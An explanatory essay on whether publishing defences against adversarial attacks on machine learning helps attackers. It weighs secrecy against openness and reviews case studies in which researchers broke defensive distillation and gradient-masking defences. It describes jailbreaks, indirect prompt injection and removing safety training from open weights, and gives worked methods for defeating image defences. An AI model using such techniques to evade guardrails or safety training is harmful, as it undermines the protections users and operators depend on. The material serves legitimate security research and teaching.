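# Does publishing a defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning help attackers?

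## What a published defence tells its readers

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. A defence is any change to a model, its training or its surroundings meant to stop such inputs from working. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, and they usually publish the method, often with the code and sometimes with a study of how the defence changes the model's inner workings. Attackers can read this too. People disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an attack is and what information it needs.

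### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added noise too faint for a person to see in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The classifier GoogLeNet identified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (recounted in *A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification*, 2021). The noise changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

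Goodfellow and colleagues explain this as the sum of many small changes. Much of what a neural network does is close to taking weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose an attacker changes each of *n* pixels by a tiny amount ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If the weights have average size *m*, the sum rises by ε*mn*. Each change is invisible, but a photograph has so many pixels that the total can be enough to change the network's answer. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. The attacker therefore needs to know, or guess well, which way to change each pixel, and that depends on the model.

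Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however visible the alteration. In their example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match crops or re-films the picture to get past a copyright detector, and viewers don't mind the visible cropping.

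Attacks on language models take other forms. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model, and note that the victim is often the user. Text is made of discrete words, so attackers can't change it by amounts too small to see. Instead, they search automatically for wordings that work, or write them by hand.

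For all these attacks, researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Even without seeing the parameters, attackers can often find an adversarial example for an image classifier in fewer than 1,000 tries.

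Attackers can also avoid probing the target at all. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another, even when the two differ in design and training data. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack on a surrogate model they control and then use it on a target that outsiders cannot inspect. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) study the strictest version, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

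An attacker can know how a defence works without knowing the model's parameters. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker starts only after the defender has specified the defence completely. NIST's taxonomy classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, and in academic tests the attacker usually does know both the defence and the parameters. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads a paper about the defence of a closed commercial system may learn the method but not the parameters. The taxonomy calls attacks with such partial knowledge "gray-box".

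### The attack and the defence as formulas

An attacker who may alter an image only slightly faces this problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the alteration. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. The formula describes the alteration that makes the model most wrong without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$.

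Finding the exact maximum is usually out of reach, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. The method uses only the sign of each value and moves every pixel the full distance allowed. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it. Both attacks need the gradient, which anyone with the model's parameters can compute directly. Black-box attackers have to estimate it from the model's outputs or use the gradient of a surrogate model.

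The best-known defence, adversarial training, has the same formula inside it. The model trains on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

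The inner maximisation is the attack. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ means the average over images and labels drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation is the search for parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the resulting images. The one-step attack was useful here because it takes little computation, and, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, adversarial training needs a fresh adversarial version of every training image.

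In 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%, so the defence seems to need training examples generated by a real attack. Mądry and colleagues later trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. The 18-point gap is one rough measure of how much access to the parameters helped an attacker, for one model in 2017, but it doesn't measure how much reading the paper helped.

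### Layers of disclosure

"Publishing a defence" can mean several things, and they need not come together. Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a guardrail, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. The company could disclose any of these:

- the fact that the guardrail exists
- its mechanism: say, a second model scores every message for danger, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold
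- its code and weights (the trained parameters), with which anyone can run the filter at home
- its secret settings, such as the value of the threshold or a list of blocked phrases
- an explanation of how the guardrail changes the system's behaviour, for instance which features of a message raise its score

The first item is hard to hide from anyone who uses the chatbot and runs into refusals. A research paper normally describes the mechanism. Code and weights give an attacker much more, because they make it possible to compute gradients for the filter and to test inputs in private, without leaving a record in the company's logs.

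Published code also saves work for anyone testing the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier analysis of defences from a 2018 conference, in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating their security. The paper recommends that researchers release both source code and trained models, partly because a typical eight-page conference paper can't specify every detail of a method. Published code presumably saves attackers the same time.

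Even advocates of openness allow defenders to keep some settings secret. Computer security has long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for keeping a value secret. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. The guardrail's threshold is harder to classify. The company can change it quickly, but anyone who can send unlimited messages and see which ones get through learns something about where it is set.

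The last and least familiar layer goes beyond the recipe for a defence and explains how the defence changes what happens inside the model. For example, *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) shows which neurons matter before and after a network is defended. Researchers can publish such an explanation while keeping the weights private, or release the weights before anyone can explain them.

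### Publishing an attack and publishing a defence

Most debate about dangerous publications in security concerns attacks. An attack paper gives readers a method that already works against a known kind of target, and sometimes a program to run. *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, describes adversaries who pick a target and then look for research and ready-made code for attacking that class of model. Readers of a defence paper learn how the defence works but still have to find a way to defeat it.

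Attack and defence papers also differ in etiquette. A defence paper normally reports no flaw in anyone else's system, so its authors have nobody to warn. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out to break thirteen published defences. Before submitting their paper, they contacted the researchers behind every defence and offered them code or adversarial examples to check the results. They also released the code for all their attacks.

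In practice, attack papers and defence papers overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced their one-step attack and their version of adversarial training in the same paper, and explaining adversarial training requires explaining the attack it uses. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) calls testing against adaptive attacks a mandatory step before publishing a new defence, so a careful defence paper contains the best attacks its authors could devise against their own defence. A released model can also be useful to an attacker. Awad and colleagues, who released all their models and code, ask whether adversarially trained models make stronger surrogates for attacking other people's systems.

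### The case for withholding and the case for publishing

The worry about defences is a dual-use argument, an argument about knowledge that serves harmful and beneficial ends alike. It has four premises.

1. Publishing a defence gives would-be attackers information that they would otherwise lack, or would get only later and at greater cost.
2. Some of them find this information, understand it, and have a target to use it on.
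3. With it, their attacks succeed more often or cost less than they would have without it.
4. The attackers' gain outweighs what defenders gain from the same publication.

Conclusion: publishing the defence leaves systems less secure on balance, so researchers should withhold or delay at least the details that help attackers most.

MITRE largely assumes the first three in its catalogue. It classes gathering details of a victim's AI capabilities and research efforts as "reconnaissance", the stage that prepares for later operations. *Search Open Technical Databases* adds that an adversary may use published research to choose targets or tailor an attack, and that knowing the underlying architecture helps in building a more realistic surrogate. The matching countermeasure is to limit what an organisation releases about the machine learning in its products, according to the copy of the catalogue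 hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Vassilev and colleagues also list limits on public information among the measures that may make attacks on language models harder, but warn that such limits can hinder good uses.

The order in which attacker and defender move gives a more abstract reason for premise 3. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who commits to a method without considering the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train against it. An attacker who moves second and builds the attack around the defender's model leaves no fixed pattern to learn. On this view, publishing a defence while it protects a live system resembles letting the attacker move second.

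The main counter-argument also has four premises, numbered here from 5 so that each keeps its own number.

5. Attackers can discover or get round an undisclosed defence anyway, so a defence that relies on their ignorance gives little lasting protection.
6. The builders of a defence cannot establish by their own tests that it works. Outsiders find flaws that the builders miss, and they need the details to do it.
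7. Defenders act on what comes out: they abandon defences that fail, repair weak ones and build on those that hold.
8. These gains outweigh whatever help attackers get in the meantime.

Conclusion: publishing the defence leaves systems more secure on balance, so researchers should publish it in full, including the explanation of why it works.

In support of premise 5, Carlini and colleagues hold that nobody can reasonably assume a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access. The 2020 paper on stochastic regularization describes a defence that fails against adaptive attacks as in essence "security by obscurity". Premise 6 rests on the fact that one success is enough to show that an attack works, whereas showing that a defence works means ruling out every attack within the stated limits, including those nobody has thought of. *Defensive Distillation is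 Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) therefore advises researchers to find out why an attack fails against their defence, since the reason may be superficial and a slightly modified attack may succeed. Mądry and colleagues acted on premise 6 when they released their code and challenged other researchers to attack their networks.

Premises 1 to 3 and premises 5 to 7 could nearly all be true together. Publication might help attackers in the short run, for example, and still be the only way to learn which defences are worth having. But premises 4 and 8 give opposite answers to the same comparison. Researchers have sometimes settled that comparison in a sentence. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) grants that its findings "could conceivably be utilized by a malicious actor" and states a belief that the benefits are greater, without estimating either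 side. The answer may also depend on what is disclosed. For example, someone could accept premise 4 for a guardrail's list of blocked phrases and premise 8 for its mechanism.

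## Theoretical arguments for secrecy and for openness

Computer security inherited its preference for openness over secrecy from military cryptography, and most security engineers now consider the question settled. It is less clear that this preference carries over to machine learning, because it depends on the defender having something that is easy to keep secret and being able to fix the flaws that outsiders find.

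### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Security then depends on the key, which the cipher's users can change whenever they like. Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used."

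Under this principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it. An army could follow the principle while keeping its cipher machines locked up. The principle therefore fits well with premise 5, that attackers can get round an undisclosed defence anyway. The reason to publish has to come from premise 6, that outsiders find flaws the builders miss.

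Security engineers accept that hiding a design can work. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) call the intuition technically correct: if a builder installs the best available protections and keeps quiet about them, an attacker has to work out the design before looking for holes in it. They object to obscurity as the main protection, because it gives the owner a false sense of security and tends to make the design worse over the years, since fewer people examine it and report what is wrong. One way to tell whether a company uses secrecy as an extra layer or as its main defence is to ask whether its guardrail would work nearly as well the day after the design leaked.

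Researchers on adversarial examples mostly adopted the strict version of the rule. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study attackers who don't know about the defence, except to show that it fails even against them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies the "open design" rule that Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for computer systems in 1975, and calls the gains from a secret design "quite limited". Its example is a model whose gradients have become useless to attackers as a side effect of adversarial training. The attacker develops the attack on another model with informative gradients, then transfers it to the defended model, which works better than attacking that model directly. This is good evidence about hidden gradients, but it doesn't show that attackers can do without every other kind of hidden information as easily.

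*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle, arguing that it lets attackers probe the defender freely while the defender must resist whole families of attacks, whatever their details. This imbalance of information makes security look like a game rigged for the attacker, which resembles Gilmer and colleagues' point about attackers who move second. The paper also observes that people use obscurity all the time in practice, but without any method.

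### What plays the part of the key

Any random string of the right length works equally well as a cryptographic key, so the owner of a leaked key can replace it at once. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Keys therefore meet both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret, because they are easy to replace and queries to the system don't reveal them.

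*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a machine-learning defence with a public algorithm and a secret key. It concentrates on attackers who know the algorithm but lack the key, and leaves aside white-box attackers, who would have both.

*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that watches a network's activations, the values its neurons produce while processing an input, and flags unusual ones. A secret key determines which activations the detector checks and how. A vendor could use different keys in the versions it sells to the mass market and to industry. According to the paper, adversarial examples developed against the mass-market version should then fail on the industrial one. The paper also says that attackers might work out the check by feeding in many inputs, so the key may not be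 hard to extract. The proposed remedy is to change the key, which is easy to do.

Most defences have no part that works like a cryptographic key. The model's weights are the obvious candidate, and a company can keep them private, but they make a poor key. Every output depends on the weights, so every query reveals a little about them. Replacing them means retraining the model, at least in part. Even then, old adversarial examples may still work, because adversarial examples transfer between models, whereas an old key is useless for reading new messages.

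The company can edit a guardrail's list of blocked phrases in minutes, but it can't replace a leaked list with a random new one, because the new list has to stop the same requests. It can only add to the list or rephrase it, so an attacker who has seen the old version has a good idea of what the new one contains. The guardrail's threshold also has few workable settings. If the score runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are only about a hundred to choose from, and most would block ordinary customers or let nearly everything through.

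*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes documents that describe whole AI systems to the public. They would include a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but filter thresholds, test prompts and recipes for getting past the filter would be shared only through trusted channels. This division seems reasonable, provided the company accepts that keeping a threshold secret only delays attackers and expects it to become known. A recipe for getting past the filter, unlike a threshold, is itself an attack, and keeping it private is useful mainly while someone is working on a fix.

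### What computer security's experience can and can't show

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI researchers from decades of argument about transparency in computer security, though they discuss openness about AI systems in general rather than defences against adversarial examples in particular. First, developers should state the threats a system does not protect against as carefully as the threats it does. Second, they should invite outsiders to look for flaws and have an established process for handling the reports. Third, when people can't avoid a technology or judge it for themselves, institutions have to give them reasons for trust.

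Information that helps users is hard to separate from information that helps attackers when developers follow the advice to state what a defence doesn't cover. A hospital that reads "this filter was not designed for text inside images" learns not to rely on it there, but an attacker can use the same sentence to decide where to start.

Their case study is anonymisation, a kind of defence. Companies and public bodies removed names from records, such as Netflix film-viewing histories, census data and student records, so that they could release them safely. In a series of papers around the 2000s, researchers identified people in such data. Others had voiced doubts earlier, but it took working attacks to persuade organisations to change their habits. Researchers went on to develop differential privacy, a mathematical framework that allows precise statements about how much a release can reveal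 about one person. This is close to the sequence in premises 6 and 7, in which outsiders break a defence and defenders replace it with something better. It also had victims, because nobody could take back the data already released.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with software fails in one respect. Many AI systems, including some guardrails, optimise a numerical score that stands in for what their designers want. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If people know the score, they can game it, which makes the system less useful to everyone. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue to this problem in security research. They still see a case for disclosing such scores, since nobody can understand or audit a system properly without knowing what it optimises. For guardrails, this leaves the conflict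 unresolved, because auditors and attackers both want to see the score.

They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Much of the rest of the case relies on collective memory, and Hall and colleagues describe the written record as relatively sparse and scattered.

### A game between good and bad hackers

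Park and Park (2026) try to give that experience a theoretical basis in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. They model one argument for openness, which is that secrecy lets bad people find flaws before good people do.

In the simplest version there are two hackers and two systems, identical except that one is open and the other closed. Each hacker is good or bad. Good hackers report flaws so that someone can fix them, and bad ones exploit or sell them. Examining the open system costs nothing, while examining the closed one costs *k*. Each hacker picks a system, and whoever finds a flaw there first wins it. If several hackers pick the same system, hacker *i* wins with probability

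$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and $w$ is a weight that rises with skill. A hacker alone on a system wins for certain. Winning is worth $V_B$ to a bad hacker and a smaller amount, $V_G$, to a good one. Interviews with security researchers support that ordering: exploiting a flaw or selling it can bring in far more money than reporting it.

A hacker weighs the better chance of winning the closed system, where there is less competition, against the cost of getting in. With $p_C$ and $p_O$ as the chances of winning the closed and the open system, the closed one is worth choosing when

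$$V\,(p_C - p_O) > k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $V_B = 10$, $V_G = 3$ and $k = 2$. A bad hacker chooses the closed system if the chance of winning there is more than 20 percentage points higher, while a good hacker needs a difference of about 67 points. Secrecy therefore deters good hackers more than bad ones. Park and Park prove that, if $V_B$ is at least $2k$ and a system has a winner, the winner is more likely to be bad when the system is closed. In the example, a value of $k$ above 5 could keep both hackers away from the closed system, in which case secrecy would have protected it.

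The general versions of the model have many hackers, whose number is uncertain, and rewards that vary from person to person but tend to be higher for bad hackers. The result about the mix of winners still holds, for any finite number of systems. But the mix does not determine the risk of attack, because a closed system may have no winner. Suppose someone finds a flaw in an open system 99% of the time and in a closed one 30% of the time, and that bad hackers make 20% of the finds in the open system and 50% in the closed one. The closed system attracts a worse mix of hackers, but bad hackers win there only 15% of the time, against about 20% in the open system.

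Park and Park's answer to this depends on the number of hackers. If enough hackers are looking, one of them wins on nearly every system, open or closed, and the closed system is then worse, provided that very large rewards are rarer among good hackers than among bad ones. To estimate how many hackers are enough, they compared one open and one closed system of equal value and assumed that a fifth of hackers are bad. When bad hackers valued a win twice as much as good ones on average, between 6 and 28 hackers were enough, depending on the cost of entry and the spread of skill. When bad hackers valued it only about 5% more, the number needed ranged from 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, so the true numbers may be much lower. The theorem looks convincing for a famous chatbot but less so for a regional bank's fraud filter, because very few people may ever study the filter.

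Some of the assumptions also fit machine-learning defences badly. The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems without spending any effort or money. If everyone has to spend even a little, the result for very large numbers of hackers can fail, though Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. Testing a published defence properly takes real work, even when the code is public. "Open" in the model also includes payments for reports and promises not to sue researchers, neither of which comes with a paper about a defence.

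A bigger gap is that the model leaves out what happens after a flaw is discovered. In the model, a good hacker finding a flaw first improves security because the flaw then gets fixed. Park and Park discuss the recent surge in flaws found with AI tools, which human developers are struggling to patch. They argue that it would strengthen their result, because good hackers would lose motivation as their reports were ignored and bad hackers might gain more. They may be right about who would look for flaws, but a good hacker finding a flaw first matters much less if nobody fixes it.

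### When the flaw is hard to fix

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Can Open Be Too Open?* on that gap. They review research on fully transparent language models, whose developers publish the weights, the training data, and the code and documentation behind the training. Tramèr has himself published attacks on other researchers' defences, so the argument does not come from opponents of open research.

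They identify four ways in which such a model differs from open-source software:

- Anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the copies bit by bit. Retraining a large model is expensive and gives different weights each time, so outsiders can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights.
- A software patch may change a few lines. Cheap corrections to a language model are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem better, and retraining from scratch costs too much to repeat after every discovery.
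- People install software updates to protect themselves. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to harm others has no reason to update it, and the developer can't recall a copy that is already on that person's computer.
- Programmers write code for people to read. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights, so making them public brings in fewer useful reviewers.

Open weights help attackers most. They allow white-box attacks, which can outperform the best black-box ones. Further training can cheaply remove a model's safety training, and successful attacks sometimes transfer to other models. With open data, attackers can see which languages have little safety training data and more easily choose one in which the model refuses less reliably. Zingg and colleagues report some evidence that access to a model's guardrails, which are part of the pipeline, raises the success rate of attacks.

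They acknowledge that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models came from work on open ones, and that black-box attacks often succeed already, which limits how much openness can help attackers. But they conclude that for jailbreaks and prompt injection "the scale tips in favor of the adversary", because patching is hard and nobody can withdraw a released model.

This argument is strongest when publishing a defence means releasing weights. It is much weaker for a paper that explains how a guardrail works when the guardrail runs on the company's own servers, because the company can replace it overnight for every user. Even then, repair is difficult if nobody knows how to build a better guardrail. Zingg and colleagues reject both "more open" and "more closed" as general rules. They suggest that open weights may suit users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, that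 a closed model may suit users with little technical skill, and that a regulator might inspect a closed model privately.

They also cite an earlier study that found no significant difference between open- and closed-source software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. This counts against a simple belief that open code has fewer flaws, but it doesn't contradict Park and Park, whose theorem is about who finds a flaw first.

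### What each side would know anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to think about these cases. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, when both sides of the debate borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was careless, because whether openness helps depends on features that differ from field to field. They set out to list those features.

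How much a publication helps attackers depends first on what they would know without it, since they might discover the same thing themselves or hear it from each other. If they wouldn't, it helps them only if they read the work, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used for attack. For example, knowing how a detection system is designed can help someone avoid detection. The most dangerous readers are in a "Goldilocks zone" between people who can't understand a paper and people who could have written it, since neither of those groups gains anything from reading it.

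What an author releases determines which attackers benefit. A new insight helps skilled attackers who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts could have rebuilt it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

For defenders, the same two questions apply, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The answers are all favourable for ordinary software, but not for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, though publishing was normal in computer security, where he had trained.

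Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument for publication that someone else would soon have published the same thing, because every research group could say this about every other. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, which no one can patch. This reason applies only partly to defences against adversarial examples, where the repair is at least technical. In a more relevant example, the builders of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, also built a detector for its output. When they filtered the articles through the detector, the ones that got past it were harder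 to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make the detector freely available, and it is a small, concrete instance of premise 3.

### A toy calculation

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a simple one can hold their main factors:

$$G_A = (1-p_A)\,u_A\,H \qquad\qquad G_D = (1-p_D)\,u_D\,B$$

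The attackers' gain from publication, $G_A$, depends on $p_A$, the share of the published knowledge they would have had anyway; $u_A$, the share of the new part that they can use; and $H$, the harm they could do if they had and used all of it. The defenders' gain, $G_D$, has the same form, but $H$ is replaced by $B$, the harm that defenders could prevent.

Suppose attackers would have known 80% of what a paper discloses anyway, can use half of the rest, and could do at most 100 units of harm. Publishing then adds (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm. Suppose also that defenders would have known only 30%, can use 40% of the rest, and could prevent at most 60 units. Publishing then prevents (1 − 0.3) × 0.4 × 60 = 16.8 units, so on balance it reduces harm by 6.8 units, even though attackers could do more harm than defenders could prevent.

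If the flaw is hard to repair and defenders can act on only a tenth of what they learn, their gain falls to 4.2 and the answer reverses. With the other numbers fixed, the break-even point is reached when defenders can act on about 24% of what they learn.

| Case | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 16.8 | publish |
| Defenders can act on a tenth of what they learn | 10 | 4.2 | withhold |
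| Attackers would have known only 60% anyway | 20 | 16.8 | withhold |
| Defenders can act on a tenth, but attackers would have known 95% anyway | 2.5 | 4.2 | publish |

Much of the disagreement in this section comes from different guesses about these quantities. Followers of Kerckhoffs take $p_A$ to be close to 1, in which case there is little to lose by publishing. Zingg and colleagues think $u_D$ is low for language models. Neither position is unreasonable, and theory alone cannot settle which is right for a given defence. That would take experiments that give attackers different amounts of information and compare how often they succeed, as well as evidence of what defenders did after a defence failed.

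The formula would have flaws even with better numbers. It ignores timing, although attackers may gain in the first week and defenders over several years, a problem that disclosure deadlines in software are meant to manage. It treats all attackers alike, so it misses the Goldilocks zone. It also treats the factors as separate, when one decision can change several of them. Releasing code, for example, raises both $u_A$ and $u_D$, and the formula doesn't show which rises more. Some researchers have begun to replace guesses with data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, measures the payoffs in a game where the defender may hide whether the model has a defence.

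## Experiments in which attackers study a defence and break it

Most of the evidence on premises 1 to 3 comes from researchers who act as attackers. They pick a published defence, read the paper, usually run the code, and design an attack based on what they find. The attack usually works. Judging whether publication helped requires knowing which fact about the defence guided the attack, and whether the attacker could have succeeded without knowing it.

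### Defensive distillation

Papernot and four colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, one for each class, into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, its probability is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, relabels the training images with that network's probabilities, and trains a second network of the same design on the new labels. The developer then deploys the second network with the temperature set back to 1. Papernot and colleagues derived mathematically that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel, which means smaller gradients. The success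 rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner rebuilt the defence and examined why an existing attack failed on it. Training at temperature $T$ divides the network's scores by $T$, and the network had learned to produce scores about $T$ times larger, which cancels the division. With $T$ at 100, the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

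A two-class example shows why this stops an attack. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and a small change to a pixel shifts them noticeably. Scores of 300 and 100 give the second class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A small change to a pixel then shifts that probability by too little for a computer to normally register, so the gradient is effectively zero. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the original probabilities and a usable gradient.

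Carlini and Wagner made that change and two smaller ones to the attack. The modified attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images, up from 0.45%, by altering an average of 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation had added no security.

They were guided by the role of the temperature, which the 2015 paper had explained. This seems to support premise 3, but other attacks soon worked without that knowledge. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. An attacker could also train an undefended surrogate to imitate the distilled model, then use adversarial examples made for the surrogate against the target, without knowing that the target had a defence.

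The defence's inventors at first defended it, reporting later in July in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) that distillation still stopped two older attacks. This was true but offered little reassurance, because newer attacks existed. A year later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017), they accepted that attackers could evade the original and proposed a revised version. The revised version was about as resistant to white-box attacks as to transfer attacks, which suggests that it did not merely hide gradients. It reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by about one percentage point, and they called the evaluation preliminary.

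### Defences that hide gradients

Papernot and McDaniel call the original failure gradient masking, meaning that the defence spoils the gradients attackers follow but leaves the model's mistakes in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found the same problem in seven. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

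Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel, with brightness between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.40, and answers "cat" if the result is positive. As a defence, the developer first rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.25. A pixel of 0.60 becomes 0.50, so the score is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and the answer is "cat". The attacker may change the pixel by at most 0.25.

A pixel of 0.59 or 0.61 also rounds to 0.50, so a tiny change doesn't change the score. The gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient stalls. An attacker who knows about the rounding can reason that the rounded value stays close to the original, so over larger distances the two rise and fall together. The attacker therefore treats the gradient of the rounding step as 1, which implies that the score falls as the pixel gets darker. So the attacker darkens the pixel by the full 0.25, from 0.60 to 0.35.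 This rounds to 0.25, the score is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

Athalye and colleagues used this trick against rounding and image compression, two of the five image transformations tested in one of the conference papers. They used the real defence to compute the model's answer and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For two other transformations, which also involve chance, they combined the trick with averaging over random draws. With the strongest of the five, the classifier had kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, and their attacks reduced this to 0%.

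The attack relies on the defence returning an image close to the one it received, which an attacker could guess about almost any filter that cleans up images. An attacker who didn't know about the rounding could also try a few pixel values and see how the score changes. This takes very few queries for one pixel, but a photograph has so many pixels that knowing about the rounding saves a lot of queries.

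Other defences rely on randomness. One resizes each image at random and pads it with a random border, so that an attack prepared for one size and position will fail on another. Its designers dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack that accounts for many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over random draws, which requires knowing what kind of randomness the defence uses but not the particular values drawn. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The defence failed even though randomness drawn afresh for each input meets Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a legitimate secret.

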